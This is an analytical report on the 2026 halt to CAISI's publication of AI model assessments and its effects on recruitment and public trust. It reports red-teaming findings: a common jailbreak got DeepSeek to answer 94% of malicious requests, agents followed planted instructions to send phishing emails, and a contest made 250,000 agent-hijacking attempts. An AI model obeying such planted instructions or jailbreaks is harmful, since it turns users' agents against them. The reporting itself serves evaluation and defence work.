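On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to senior administration officials about the limits on access to advanced models. The administration had recently forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. MeriTalk reported that the senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that a "black-box" process would push customers towards Chinese models, because nobody could predict when an American one might become unavailable.

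The senators' letter concerned access to models and the unpublished framework, and MeriTalk's account of it did not mention CAISI's reports. AP wrote that Congress began asking in August why those reports had stopped, but did not name the members who asked. When AP asked the White House about the centre in November, it received a general statement about American leadership and no specific answers.

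The Protect Democracy Project requested the framework records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal documents unless an exemption applies. On 1 September it sued four parts of the government to get them. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the organisation acted because it believed the administration was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them, without legal authority or congressional oversight.

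The administration restricted Anthropic's models earlier in the summer. Competitors that saw this happen may not feel free to refuse the framework, even though the administration would describe it as voluntary.

In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join Gold Eagle, the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal basis for both schemes. On 30 October the government refused the whole request in a letter. The Information saw the letter and reported the refusal. The fullest summary of the letter is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a little-known blog. According to this summary, officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and said they could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

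The government had to list the records it was withholding. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, for classified information, information that another law protects, and internal deliberations and legal advice. The list also includes a draft executive order on AI security, dated nine days before Trump signed the June order.

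Only the first exemption concerns danger. The exemption for deliberations is meant to let officials give frank advice before a decision, which is an understandable reason to withhold a draft order. It is harder to see why the exemption should cover every word of a finished framework that companies are supposed to follow. A judge can read the documents in private and decide whether the government applied the exemptions correctly, so the refusal may not be final.

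Protect Democracy's lawsuit concerns the rules for testing, and a win would not release any of CAISI's findings. But the suit has already made the government admit that a document exists and state its date, length and the grounds for withholding it. Outsiders have no list of these details for the model assessments that CAISI has completed but not published.

### Whether publication has resumed

The halt was not complete. On 17 July CAISI released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, nine days after finishing it. The same month, it took part in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI published. Either the June instruction did not cover Chinese models, or someone gave permission for these two. Either way, officials were deciding what the public could read based on who made the model.

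Another project involving CAISI became public in October, when Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemical procedures that can be used for good or harm. Scale had developed the questions under a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models on them. The models answered about half correctly, and the best managed about two-thirds. The models usually answered even the questions they had identified as open to misuse.

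DualChem shows that when a government body works with an outside partner, the partner may be able to publish research during a halt even if the body cannot. Scale released the results and its staff explained them to reporters, so the release is not a sign that CAISI is publishing again. This route requires a willing partner, whose interests may differ from the public's. Scale does business with AI developers and told FedScoop that the benchmark gave the government a new tool, so it had commercial reasons to publish. It might have been less willing to announce that one developer's model was dangerous.

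### Moving staff closer to the White House

The October and November reports that CAISI's senior staff would answer to the White House differ slightly. The Information, citing a White House official, described a move by three people, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. AP, citing two former government officials, described an informal arrangement. The sources are all anonymous, but they seem to come from different parts of the government, which makes the general claim more credible.

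The White House official told The Information that the administration made the move because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and because it wanted CAISI's leaders closer to the people who make decisions about AI. That could well be true. Several agencies had been working on model testing at the same time since June, and the Journal had already reported that officials were quarrelling over who did what.

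Some people told AP that CAISI might gain prominence and money from the change. Other agencies had been taking over its work during the summer. A body that publishes freely can still have little effect on policy if officials don't consult it. If CAISI's staff could tell Cairncross directly that a new model was dangerous, he might delay its release, which a report on a website could not do.

An informal arrangement, however, can make it harder to establish who stopped a report. The head of NIST is still formally CAISI's acting director, so he would be the person to ask about a missing report. If a White House official had told the staff by telephone to hold it back, the acting director could truthfully say that he had not stopped it, and Congress would then have to find out who did.

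The change could also affect what CAISI studies. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy. He pointed out that Trump had appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to the new Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads. In his view, this approach overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Staff who report to security officials will probably propose the projects those officials want, so the agenda could change again without an announcement.

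Britain's experience suggests that closeness to political leaders does not by itself end publication. UK AISI moved into the Cabinet Office in July 2026, while its chief technology officer was advising the Prime Minister, and still published its report on serious incidents in August and its findings on GPT-6 Astra in September. In Washington, by contrast, CAISI's staff would report to Cairncross, one of the officials who, according to the Journal's sources, told them to stop publishing.

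## Effects on hiring and staying

Government testing bodies recruit from much the same pool as AI companies, which can pay far more, so they have to attract people with something other than money. One thing they can offer is the freedom to publish, which a company may not allow. CAISI's researchers lost that freedom in June 2026, when the administration stopped them from publishing their assessments, though they kept their salaries and went on testing models.

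Government evaluation bodies can attract researchers with early access to models, public purpose and influence over ministers. A company researcher normally sees only the employer's own unreleased systems, while a UK AISI tester may see several companies' systems. Researchers lose this access and influence when they leave, but the papers they have published still count when they apply for their next job. Allowing them to publish costs the employer very little, and a government that forbids it may have to offer higher salaries or accept weaker candidates.

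### What biologists gave up to publish

The economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much pay scientists give up for this benefit in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He surveyed biologists at leading universities and medical centres who were finishing their first research post after a PhD, and asked about their job offers. His main sample was small, with 164 offers to 66 people. For each offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer let researchers publish their discoveries, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the recruit could continue existing research.

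Stern compared the offers each scientist had received, because comparing pay between scientists would have been misleading. Suppose a brilliant biologist has an offer of $100,000 from a firm that allows publishing, and an average one has an offer of $80,000 from a firm that forbids it. Publishing seems to go with higher pay, but only because the better scientist gets both more money and more freedom. If the brilliant biologist also has an offer of $120,000 from the firm that forbids publishing, comparing her own two offers shows that the job with publishing pays $20,000 less.

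Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, explains that Stern found a small, statistically insignificant positive link between pay and openness when he compared different scientists. When he compared offers to the same person, the more open employers paid about 17% less (−0.19 on a logarithmic scale). The pattern also held among non-academic jobs, so it was not simply a matter of universities paying less than firms.

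The pay discount may understate what openness is worth to scientists, because firms may do better research when their scientists take part in open science, and scientists may bargain for a share of the gain. In Stern's model, the pay difference between an open and a secretive employer is γ(φβ − α), where γ is the scientist's ability, α is the value the scientist puts on openness, β is what openness adds to the firm's output, and φ is the share of that addition the scientist obtains. If openness is worth $25,000 to a scientist who obtains $5,000 of the firm's gain through bargaining, the observed discount is only $20,000.

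However, the biologists probably accepted lower pay for more than the freedom to publish. Stern found that jobs with excellent colleagues and freedom to choose projects also paid less, and employers that allow publishing may well offer these too. He also could not rule out that scientists wanted publications mainly to get better jobs later.

### How much preferences vary

An average pay discount of 20% for the freedom to publish could mean that everyone would give up a fifth of their pay, or that half would give up two-fifths and the other half nothing. In the first case, an employer that banned publishing could keep its staff with a moderate raise. In the second, half the staff would hardly care about the ban and the other half would want a very large raise.

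Scientists seem to differ a lot in how much they value being able to publish. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied how more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates nearing the job market weighed industry jobs that allowed publishing against better-paid ones that did not. Some candidates were unwilling to give up publishing. *The Price of Silence*, which draws on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, reports that some scientists would give it up without extra pay.

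In the survey of life scientists, people who valued publications mainly as a way to get jobs wanted a smaller raise in return for not publishing than people who wanted to advance knowledge. This makes sense, because higher pay can make up for a weaker CV but doesn't help other researchers learn about a result. More able and better-trained scientists also wanted a larger raise.

A ban on publishing could change who works at a testing body, even if the number of staff stayed the same. The body would tend to lose able people who care about getting findings out and replace them with people more comfortable with secrecy. The replacements might also be less likely to object when a superior blocked a report for a bad reason.

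Unlike Stern's study, surveys like these can't show whether students would act on their answers. A student can easily claim that no salary would make them give up publishing, and then accept the money when a firm offers it. But a survey can keep everything else about two imaginary jobs the same, which real employers never do.

The effect may also depend on where a testing body recruits. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary and access to resources. Freedom to publish may therefore do more to attract a university researcher than someone who is already happy at an AI company.

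### Why AI researchers may be different

The pay gap is much larger in AI than in Stern's study. Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reported in March 2026 that researchers with competing offers could get packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who gave up a fifth of such a package would still be paid far more than any government salary. Few applicants to UK AISI or CAISI probably have offers that large, but many company offers include shares, whose value is hard to compare with a salary.

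AI companies also publish some of their research. Freedom to publish therefore helps a testing body attract and keep researchers only if the body lets them publish more than the companies do, or publish things the companies would not. AI researchers can also show their skill in other ways, such as releasing software, so they may depend less on papers than biologists do.

The greatest difficulty is that Stern asked about publishing discoveries in general, whereas a testing body could allow papers on methods and block reports that criticise a particular model or minister. Stern's discount cannot be used to estimate how much more that body would have to pay its researchers. The extra pay might be close to nothing for researchers who only want a good publication record, and very high for those who took the job to warn people.

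### What a 20% preference would be worth

Suppose a testing body offers a researcher £100,000 and lets her publish, while an AI company offers her £250,000 but doesn't allow publishing. Both salaries are invented. If she would accept 20% less pay for a job that lets her publish, the value of publishing in pounds depends on which salary the 20% applies to.

| How the 20% applies | Value of publishing | Share of the £150,000 gap it closes | Yearly cost of replacing it for 100 researchers |
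|---|---|---|---|
| At the government's pay level: £100,000 with publishing is as good as £125,000 without | £25,000 | One-sixth | £2.5 million |
| At the company's pay level: £200,000 with publishing is as good as £250,000 without | £50,000 | One-third | £5 million |

Either way, publishing closes much less than half the gap. The researcher will take the government job only if access, purpose and influence are together worth at least another £100,000 a year to her.

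If the testing body then banned publishing, it would have to pay her £25,000 to £50,000 more to keep the job as attractive as before. Doing this for 100 researchers would cost about 4% to 8% of UK AISI's £66 million budget, before tax and pension costs. UK AISI could perhaps afford that, but CAISI would find a similar percentage raise much harder because Congress gives it only $10 million a year.

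A body that banned publishing and could not raise salaries would lose only the people who would have chosen a company job if they couldn't publish. On the lower estimate, these people value the rest of the job at between £125,000 and £150,000 more than the company job. Anyone who values it more would stay despite the ban, and anyone who values it less would have chosen the company anyway. A modest benefit can therefore matter a lot to an employer if many of its recruits found the choice difficult.

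If the company also allowed publishing, the right to publish would not help a testing body make up for its lower pay. A testing body that banned publishing would then offer both lower pay and less freedom to publish than the company.

### What recruiters emphasise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has persuaded some people to leave highly paid jobs. It says that its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that it can "operate like a startup" within government. Its job adverts mention opportunities to publish among many other benefits. Its success in hiring therefore suggests that the whole package is attractive, but doesn't show how much publishing contributes.

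American officials talk mainly about money. Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that recruiting people to government was difficult, and that recruiting testing experts, who could easily earn more in the private sector, was harder still. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", and said this required resources. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. The bill to establish it in law would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million.

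Kratsios did not mention publishing in the remarks FedScoop reported, although he knew it was in dispute. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd had written to him and Cairncross, the national cyber director, to ask that CAISI be able to publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released, Budd wrote that published findings help other researchers and companies, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He did not argue that publishing helps recruitment.

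Kratsios had an obvious reason to prefer talking about pay, because Congress could fix pay with more money, while the restriction on publishing came from the administration he works for. He was probably still right that pay matters a great deal, and complaints about it are much older than the halt. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in 2025 that Lynne Parker, a former deputy US chief technology officer, had warned of a shortage of AI talent in government and lamented that private labs were luring experts away with much higher wages.

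However, his idea of short tours of duty makes publishing more important. A researcher who plans to spend thirty years in government can build a reputation among colleagues who see the secret work, but one who plans to return to a university after two years has to explain to outsiders what they did. A company might still value two years of confidential testing experience, so a publication ban would probably deter people on leave from universities more than people on leave from companies.

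### Collin Burns and political vetting

In April 2026, two months before the halt, the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. One source said that some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance.

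The Commerce Department gave a gentler account. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department had picked another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided on a change. Both accounts could be true if the department changed its mind because the White House told it to.

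Burns's case is some evidence that pay is not decisive. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. But Ball did not explain why Burns wanted the post, so his choice does not show that he cared about publishing. A director also has influence and public standing that an ordinary tester lacks.

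The case also shows how political vetting could deter recruits, whatever the rules on publication. A researcher who gives up shares to join CAISI may not get them back if the White House objects a week later. This risk is greatest for people from companies the administration dislikes. Yet a testing body needs people who have worked at the leading companies, because they know how those companies build their models and where the weaknesses are likely to be.

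### Chris Fall and job insecurity

Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, about six weeks after the Wall Street Journal reported the halt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported no explanation from Fall, so it does not show whether he objected to the halt, although the timing raises that suspicion. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates to replace him.

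The official had an interest in making a second change of director in three months look planned. Still, the explanation is plausible, since the department had chosen Fall very quickly when it removed Burns. Fall's case is also a poor test of whether researchers leave when they cannot publish, because another publication would have made little difference at his stage of career. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) describes a long series of management posts, including director of the Energy Department's Office of Science and vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government.

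Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the AP reported in November that CAISI still had none. Good candidates may have refused the job, the White House may have rejected them, or officials may have been unable to agree on what the job should be. Potential applicants for more junior posts would also have good reason to hesitate, because they could not know who would set their work or how long that person would stay.

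This insecurity began well before the halt. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, announced her departure in February 2025 amid fears of layoffs at NIST (Fortune, 2025). The head of NIST, Laurie Locascio, had already left to run the American National Standards Institute, a private standards organisation. That left both NIST and its AI centre without a permanent leader. Kelly praised her team's technical skill when she left and said she looked forward to its future work.

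Transformer suggested that the bill to establish CAISI in law might help it attract talent by making it more stable. Researchers could have more secure jobs, however, and still be unable to publish any of their assessments.

### Has anyone left over publication limits?

No one named in these accounts left CAISI, or refused to join it, because of limits on publishing. The AP reported that the centre had "experienced departures", but did not say how many people had left or why. Some of its most prominent researchers apparently stayed at first. In July, Transformer still listed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's models, as CAISI's head of AI safety, but that was only a month after the halt, when staff could still hope it would be short.

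The prominent departures from UK AISI also provide no evidence that freedom to publish affects whether staff stay. Irving gave family reasons when he left, and Leung moved to another role at the institute.

People in AI sometimes resign publicly over a principle. When OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings, Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in the company's robotics division, quit over the contract. She wrote that surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons had "deserved more deliberation than they got". Mint described her departure and that of a research vice-president who joined Anthropic as reminders that values often outweigh money for the most sought-after people. If CAISI's researchers had been equally outraged by the halt, one of them might have made a similar statement.

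But the lack of such a statement is weak evidence that researchers accept the halt. CAISI may have only about thirty staff, so if one in ten quit over publication, only three people would leave. Even former officials spoke to the AP only anonymously. Anyone who hopes to work for the government again has more reason to stay quiet, and people who never apply have no reason to say so publicly.

The halt could help separate the effect of publication limits from the other explanations. Pay, insecurity and political vetting affect the whole centre, but CAISI has continued to publish some work on Chinese models. If researchers who test American models left faster than colleagues on the same pay who test Chinese ones, the halt would be a likely reason. With so few staff, though, even one unrelated departure could distort the comparison. Exit interviews and short surveys of people who turn down offers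 would probably reveal more, provided the answers stayed anonymous.

### People who accept secrecy

Intelligence agencies hire mathematicians and computer scientists who know from the start that they will never publish much of their work. They accept secrecy because they want to work on problems they could not study elsewhere, or because they expect the right officials to act on what they find. An agency can also give them some of the recognition they would get from publishing by circulating their papers among colleagues with clearance, who can criticise and praise the work.

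A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director of UK AISI in September 2025, according to Transformer. Someone with that background may find the institute unusually open, while a university researcher may find it restrictive. A testing body needs both kinds of people because it has to handle dangerous material safely and produce work that outside experts respect.

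Researchers accept secrecy more easily when officials listen to them in return, but CAISI's staff could not count on this in the summer of 2026. Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration forced it offline, and that Fall had a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Yet the centre's evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among officials and business leaders close to the president.

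The June order also made the NSA a stronger competitor to CAISI for such people. The NSA's director now decides which models cross the government's threshold for hacking ability, so a hacking expert willing to work in secret may have more effect at the NSA.

The reported plan to put three senior CAISI officials under the White House might restore some of the centre's influence. But the researchers who run the tests would still depend on those officials to pass on their findings, and if the officials didn't, the researchers would have no publications to show for their work.

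## Effects on trust in the results

People outside government usually see only what officials release, so how far they should trust a report depends on the rules for releasing it as well as the quality of the test.

### What a reader can infer from a report

Suppose a hospital is choosing an AI model and, based on what it knows of similar models, thinks there is a 30% chance that this one has a serious flaw. A government body's test detects 80% of serious flaws and gives a false alarm for 10% of sound models. These numbers are invented to illustrate how different kinds of interference damage trust.

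Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The test misses 20% of flaws and correctly passes 90% of sound models, so after a clean report the chance of a flaw is:

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69 = 8.7%

Counting models gives the same answer. If the body tests 1,000 models, 300 have a serious flaw. The test catches 240 of those and misses 60. Of the 700 sound models, 70 get a false alarm and 630 pass. If the body publishes everything, 60 of the 690 clean reports (8.7%) and 240 of the 310 adverse reports (77%) are about flawed models.

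If officials rewrite half of the adverse reports as clean, 155 reports change, 120 of them about flawed models. There are now 845 clean reports, 180 of them about flawed models, so a model with a clean report has a 21% chance of being flawed. A hospital that doesn't know about the rewriting will still assume the chance is 8.7%. A model with an adverse report still has a 77% chance of being flawed.

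Suppose instead that officials withhold half of the adverse reports and publish the rest unchanged. The body tests only 600 of the 1,000 models, and readers don't know which. Those tests produce 186 adverse reports, 144 of them about flawed models. Officials withhold 93 of the adverse reports, including 72 about flawed models. The 400 untested models include another 120 with flaws. That leaves 493 models without a published report, of which 192 are flawed, so a model without a report has a 39% chance of being flawed. A model with a clean report still has an 8.7% chance.

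If the body publishes nothing, the hospital learns nothing and stays at 30%.

| What officials do | What the hospital sees | Flawed models | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Clean report | 60 of 690 | 8.7% |
| Publish everything | Adverse report | 240 of 310 | 77% |
| Rewrite half of the adverse reports as clean | Clean report | 180 of 845 | 21% |
| Withhold half of the adverse reports, after testing 60% of models | No report | 192 of 493 | 39% |
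| Publish nothing | No report | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |

Rewriting reports makes clean reports less trustworthy. If the hospital will accept a risk of up to 20%, full publication lets it choose any of the 690 models with a clean report. Once it knows about the rewriting, it cannot choose any of them and is no better off than if the body had published nothing. Withholding reports does less harm to a cautious hospital, which can still rely on the clean ones. It mainly harms people who already use one of the 93 models whose warnings officials held back. Each of those models has a 77% chance of a serious flaw, but its users can infer only a 39% chance. Stopping all reports misleads nobody, but the public learns nothing from the tests.

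Suspicion of tampering can reduce trust in reports even if nobody has changed them. If the hospital thinks there is an even chance that officials rewrite half of the adverse reports, it should read a clean report as indicating about a 16% risk. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter CAISI's findings, and that fear would hurt CAISI even if no findings were altered.

The calculation assumes that officials choose at random which reports to alter or withhold. They would more likely choose those about the worst flaws, which are the most embarrassing, so the percentages could understate the real harm.

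### When silence is bad news

A hospital that finds no report on a model may suspect that someone is hiding a bad report. In 1981, the economists Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) worked out when this suspicion is justified. Both studied sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it, but are free to say nothing.

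Suppose five developers have safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and each knows only its own score. If all five kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 50. The developers with 70 and 90 would gain by publishing, so they publish. Buyers then know that the silent developers have 10, 30 or 50, which averages 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The average for the last two is 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and buyers can correctly assume that it has the lowest score.

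This works only if buyers know the seller has a score, publishing it costs little, and the seller can't publish a false one. The seller must also want buyers to think as highly of the product as possible.

Government testing often fails the first condition, because readers don't know which models the body has tested. If the hospital knew that the body had tested all 1,000 models, a model without a report would have a 77% chance of a flaw. With 60% tested and no list, the chance is 39%, because most of the models without a report were never tested. With only 10% tested, it would be 31%, close to the 30% chance for an untested model. In the 60% case, a list of tested models, even without results, would let the hospital separate the 493 unreported models into 400 untested ones with a 30% chance of a flaw and 93 tested ones with a 77% chance.

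The last condition may fail too, since a government does not want every model to look good. A government that favours its own country's companies would rather hide bad results about domestic models and good results about foreign ones. If no report appeared, readers would then have reason to think worse of a domestic model and better of a foreign one.

A general halt, such as CAISI's on American models, removes the inference altogether, because the body is silent about safe and dangerous models alike.

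### Evidence from antidepressant trials

Researchers have measured both the withholding and the rewriting of results in medicine. American drug companies must register the trials they intend to use to get a drug approved, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results whether or not a journal publishes them. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the articles that doctors could read.

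The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, which it considered negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished and 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases. Readers would have recognised only the remaining three as negative or questionable.

Unpublished trials and misleading articles each made the published results look better. In the FDA's files, 51% of the trials were positive. Leaving trials unpublished would alone have raised that share to 73%, or 37 of the 51 published trials. Another 11 articles presented a weak result as a good one, which raised the share to 94%. The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

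Selective reporting can inflate results even when every trial is published. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that fluoxetine (Prozac) and a slow-release form of paroxetine had no unpublished trials, yet their measured effects were 10% and 11% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals. For mirtazapine and nefazodone, the difference was about 40%.

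Doctors could not easily have spotted the problem from the journals. One standard check is to look for small trials with suspiciously good results, which can be a sign that small trials with bad results are missing. A visual check in the same analysis found no such pattern in the published data. Readers needed the regulator's files to see the problem, and nobody outside government has equivalent files for AI tests.

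A larger study, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer drugs, for a total of 105. Journals published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the negative ones. Ten of the 25 published negative trials were reported as positive, because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main measure of success with a secondary one. Five more reported the negative result but claimed in the abstract that the treatment worked. A testing body's press release could easily misrepresent an honest technical report in the same way.

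Results described as unpublished may still have appeared in combined form. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of 74 antidepressant trials had no article of their own, but 23 of those 32 had appeared in articles combining several trials. Only 12% of the combined articles examined whether the drug beat a placebo, which was the trials' original question. Combined results in AI testing can disclose more of the unfavorable findings, as in UK AISI's Trends Report, which said that weaknesses were found in every system.

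The comparison with medicine has limits. Drug companies profit directly from favourable articles, and journals may prefer to print positive results, whereas a government testing body doesn't sell the models it tests. The antidepressant studies show how badly selective publication can mislead careful readers, but they don't measure how often governments publish selectively.

### What CAISI reported about Chinese models

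CAISI's best-known public assessments are of Chinese models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to study advanced Chinese models and publish the results.

The most contentious assessment was that of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 sets of tests, and found DeepSeek behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, for example by sending phishing emails in a simulation. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

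Four more assessments followed, and CAISI carried out the last of them jointly with the British institute.

| Model | Published | Where it did badly | Where it did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | September 2025 | With a common jailbreak, the most secure version answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January |
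| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Heavily censored in Chinese, and behind leading American models at hacking and software tasks | The most capable Chinese model at its release, and ahead of GPT-5 on one mathematics test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading American models | Cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 tests |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Never refused to develop working attacks on software flaws | No publicly available attack took control of it as an agent |
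| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts |

The last two appeared on 17 and 23 July, after the June halt.

### The charge of partiality

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Hartford called the 2025 assessment "a political hit piece disguised as science". He objected that CAISI had used private tests that nobody could repeat, had not compared DeepSeek with open models such as Llama and Mistral, and had not looked for American bias in American models. He also accused CAISI of blurring the distinction between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded model on one's own computer, which does not.

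Hartford, by his own account, makes AI models with the usual restrictions removed, so he has reason to dislike a report that treats weak safeguards as a danger. Some of his criticism is also wrong or beside the point. CAISI did include an open-weight American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. He wrote that CAISI had found no hidden spying code in DeepSeek's models, but CAISI had not reported finding any. CAISI's warning about hijacked agents applies even to a model running on the user's own computer if the agent reads emails from strangers.

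His point about private tests is stronger. There are good reasons to keep test questions private, but readers then have to trust that CAISI built the tests fairly. That was harder to do when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results, because his remarks could make readers wonder whether someone had changed the scores, even if he had not. CAISI's summary stated that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to users and to national security, but Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

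A more technical criticism concerns the eight-month gap that CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) traced the large difference in overall score to three of the nine sets of tests. The first was a set of hacking challenges, but CAISI ran DeepSeek on only part of it and estimated the rest. The second was a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language. The third was a set of abstract puzzles, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert noted that an index by the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at roughly three to seven months.

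CAISI's own figures support Brand and Lambert on where the gap comes from. DeepSeek V4 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by more than 30 percentage points on each of those three sets and by no more than 7 on the other six. The eight-month figure could still be right, because the harder tests may be the informative ones. On the mathematics tests, both models scored at least 96%, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Brand thinks open models are closer to the best closed ones than Lambert does.

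CAISI (2026) answered the charge of picking unflattering tests by saying that it had committed to the set of tests beforehand. DeepSeek, by contrast, had chosen which results to report, and on those its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI's commitment rules out selecting tests by their results, but not choosing tests on which Chinese models already had a reputation for doing badly. Outsiders can verify the commitment only if the list was published before testing began.

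The later reports give better grounds for trust. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the testers ran the model on their own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check their set-up. They also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which the model would have scored 5–10% lower. An agency that wanted the model to look bad could easily have left the prompt out. The assessment has several pages on methods, though NDTV wrote that July that CAISI had revealed little about how it evaluates language models, which is fair for its unpublished work.

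CAISI also disclosed that its hacking tests used American models with some safeguards switched off, versions that ordinary customers cannot buy. On one test of building attacks from known flaws, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%, but a hospital cannot conclude from these scores that an American product would be that much more useful for testing its own defences.

Some of CAISI's findings about American models stayed public after the June halt because reports on Chinese models included scores like these for comparison. A reader could learn how well Mythos Preview exploits flaws, but CAISI published no separate account of that model's weaknesses.

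CAISI has acknowledged that weaknesses are not limited to Chinese products. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, succeeding at least once against each of 13 leading models. CAISI helped to analyse the data with UK AISI, several AI companies and the contest's organiser, Gray Swan. The models' failure rates differed sharply, but CAISI did not identify the worst performer in its summary, whereas it names the model in every report on a Chinese one.

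Readers who suspect political pressure should discount warnings about foreign models as well as reassurance about domestic ones. In the hospital example, if officials rewrote half of the clean reports on foreign models as adverse, there would be 655 adverse reports, 270 of them about flawed models. The chance that a model with an adverse report was flawed would fall from 77% to 41%. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and that DeepSeek V4 was cheap, which makes rewriting on that scale unlikely.

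Publishing only on Chinese models does a different kind of harm. If CAISI chooses which reports to publish by the model's country of origin and not by the result, each report is as reliable as before. But someone who reads five reports on Chinese models and none on American ones may conclude that only Chinese models have flaws.

### The public

The public can lose confidence in an evaluation body because of claims it never made. Most people hear about a technical assessment secondhand, from a politician, a journalist or someone online, each of whom chooses what to pass on. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) picked out the findings on cost, hijacking and Chinese propaganda. Hartford complained that people online had gone much further, claiming that DeepSeek's files were compromised or that China was spying through them.

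How much people trust a testing body can differ from how much they should. A poll can measure people's actual trust, but people who say they trust government tests may never have heard of CAISI, and people who distrust the government may still act on a specific warning. An experiment would better measure the effect of political control. Researchers could show everyone the same report finding no problems with a model, tell half of them that a minister had been able to change the report, and ask everyone whether they would use the model.

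AP compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and shares the data. Buyers can compare cars and see that the agency publishes bad results as well as good ones. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that decisions about AI safety should likewise be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". The comparison is imperfect because AI test results, unlike crash-test results, could help someone cause harm.

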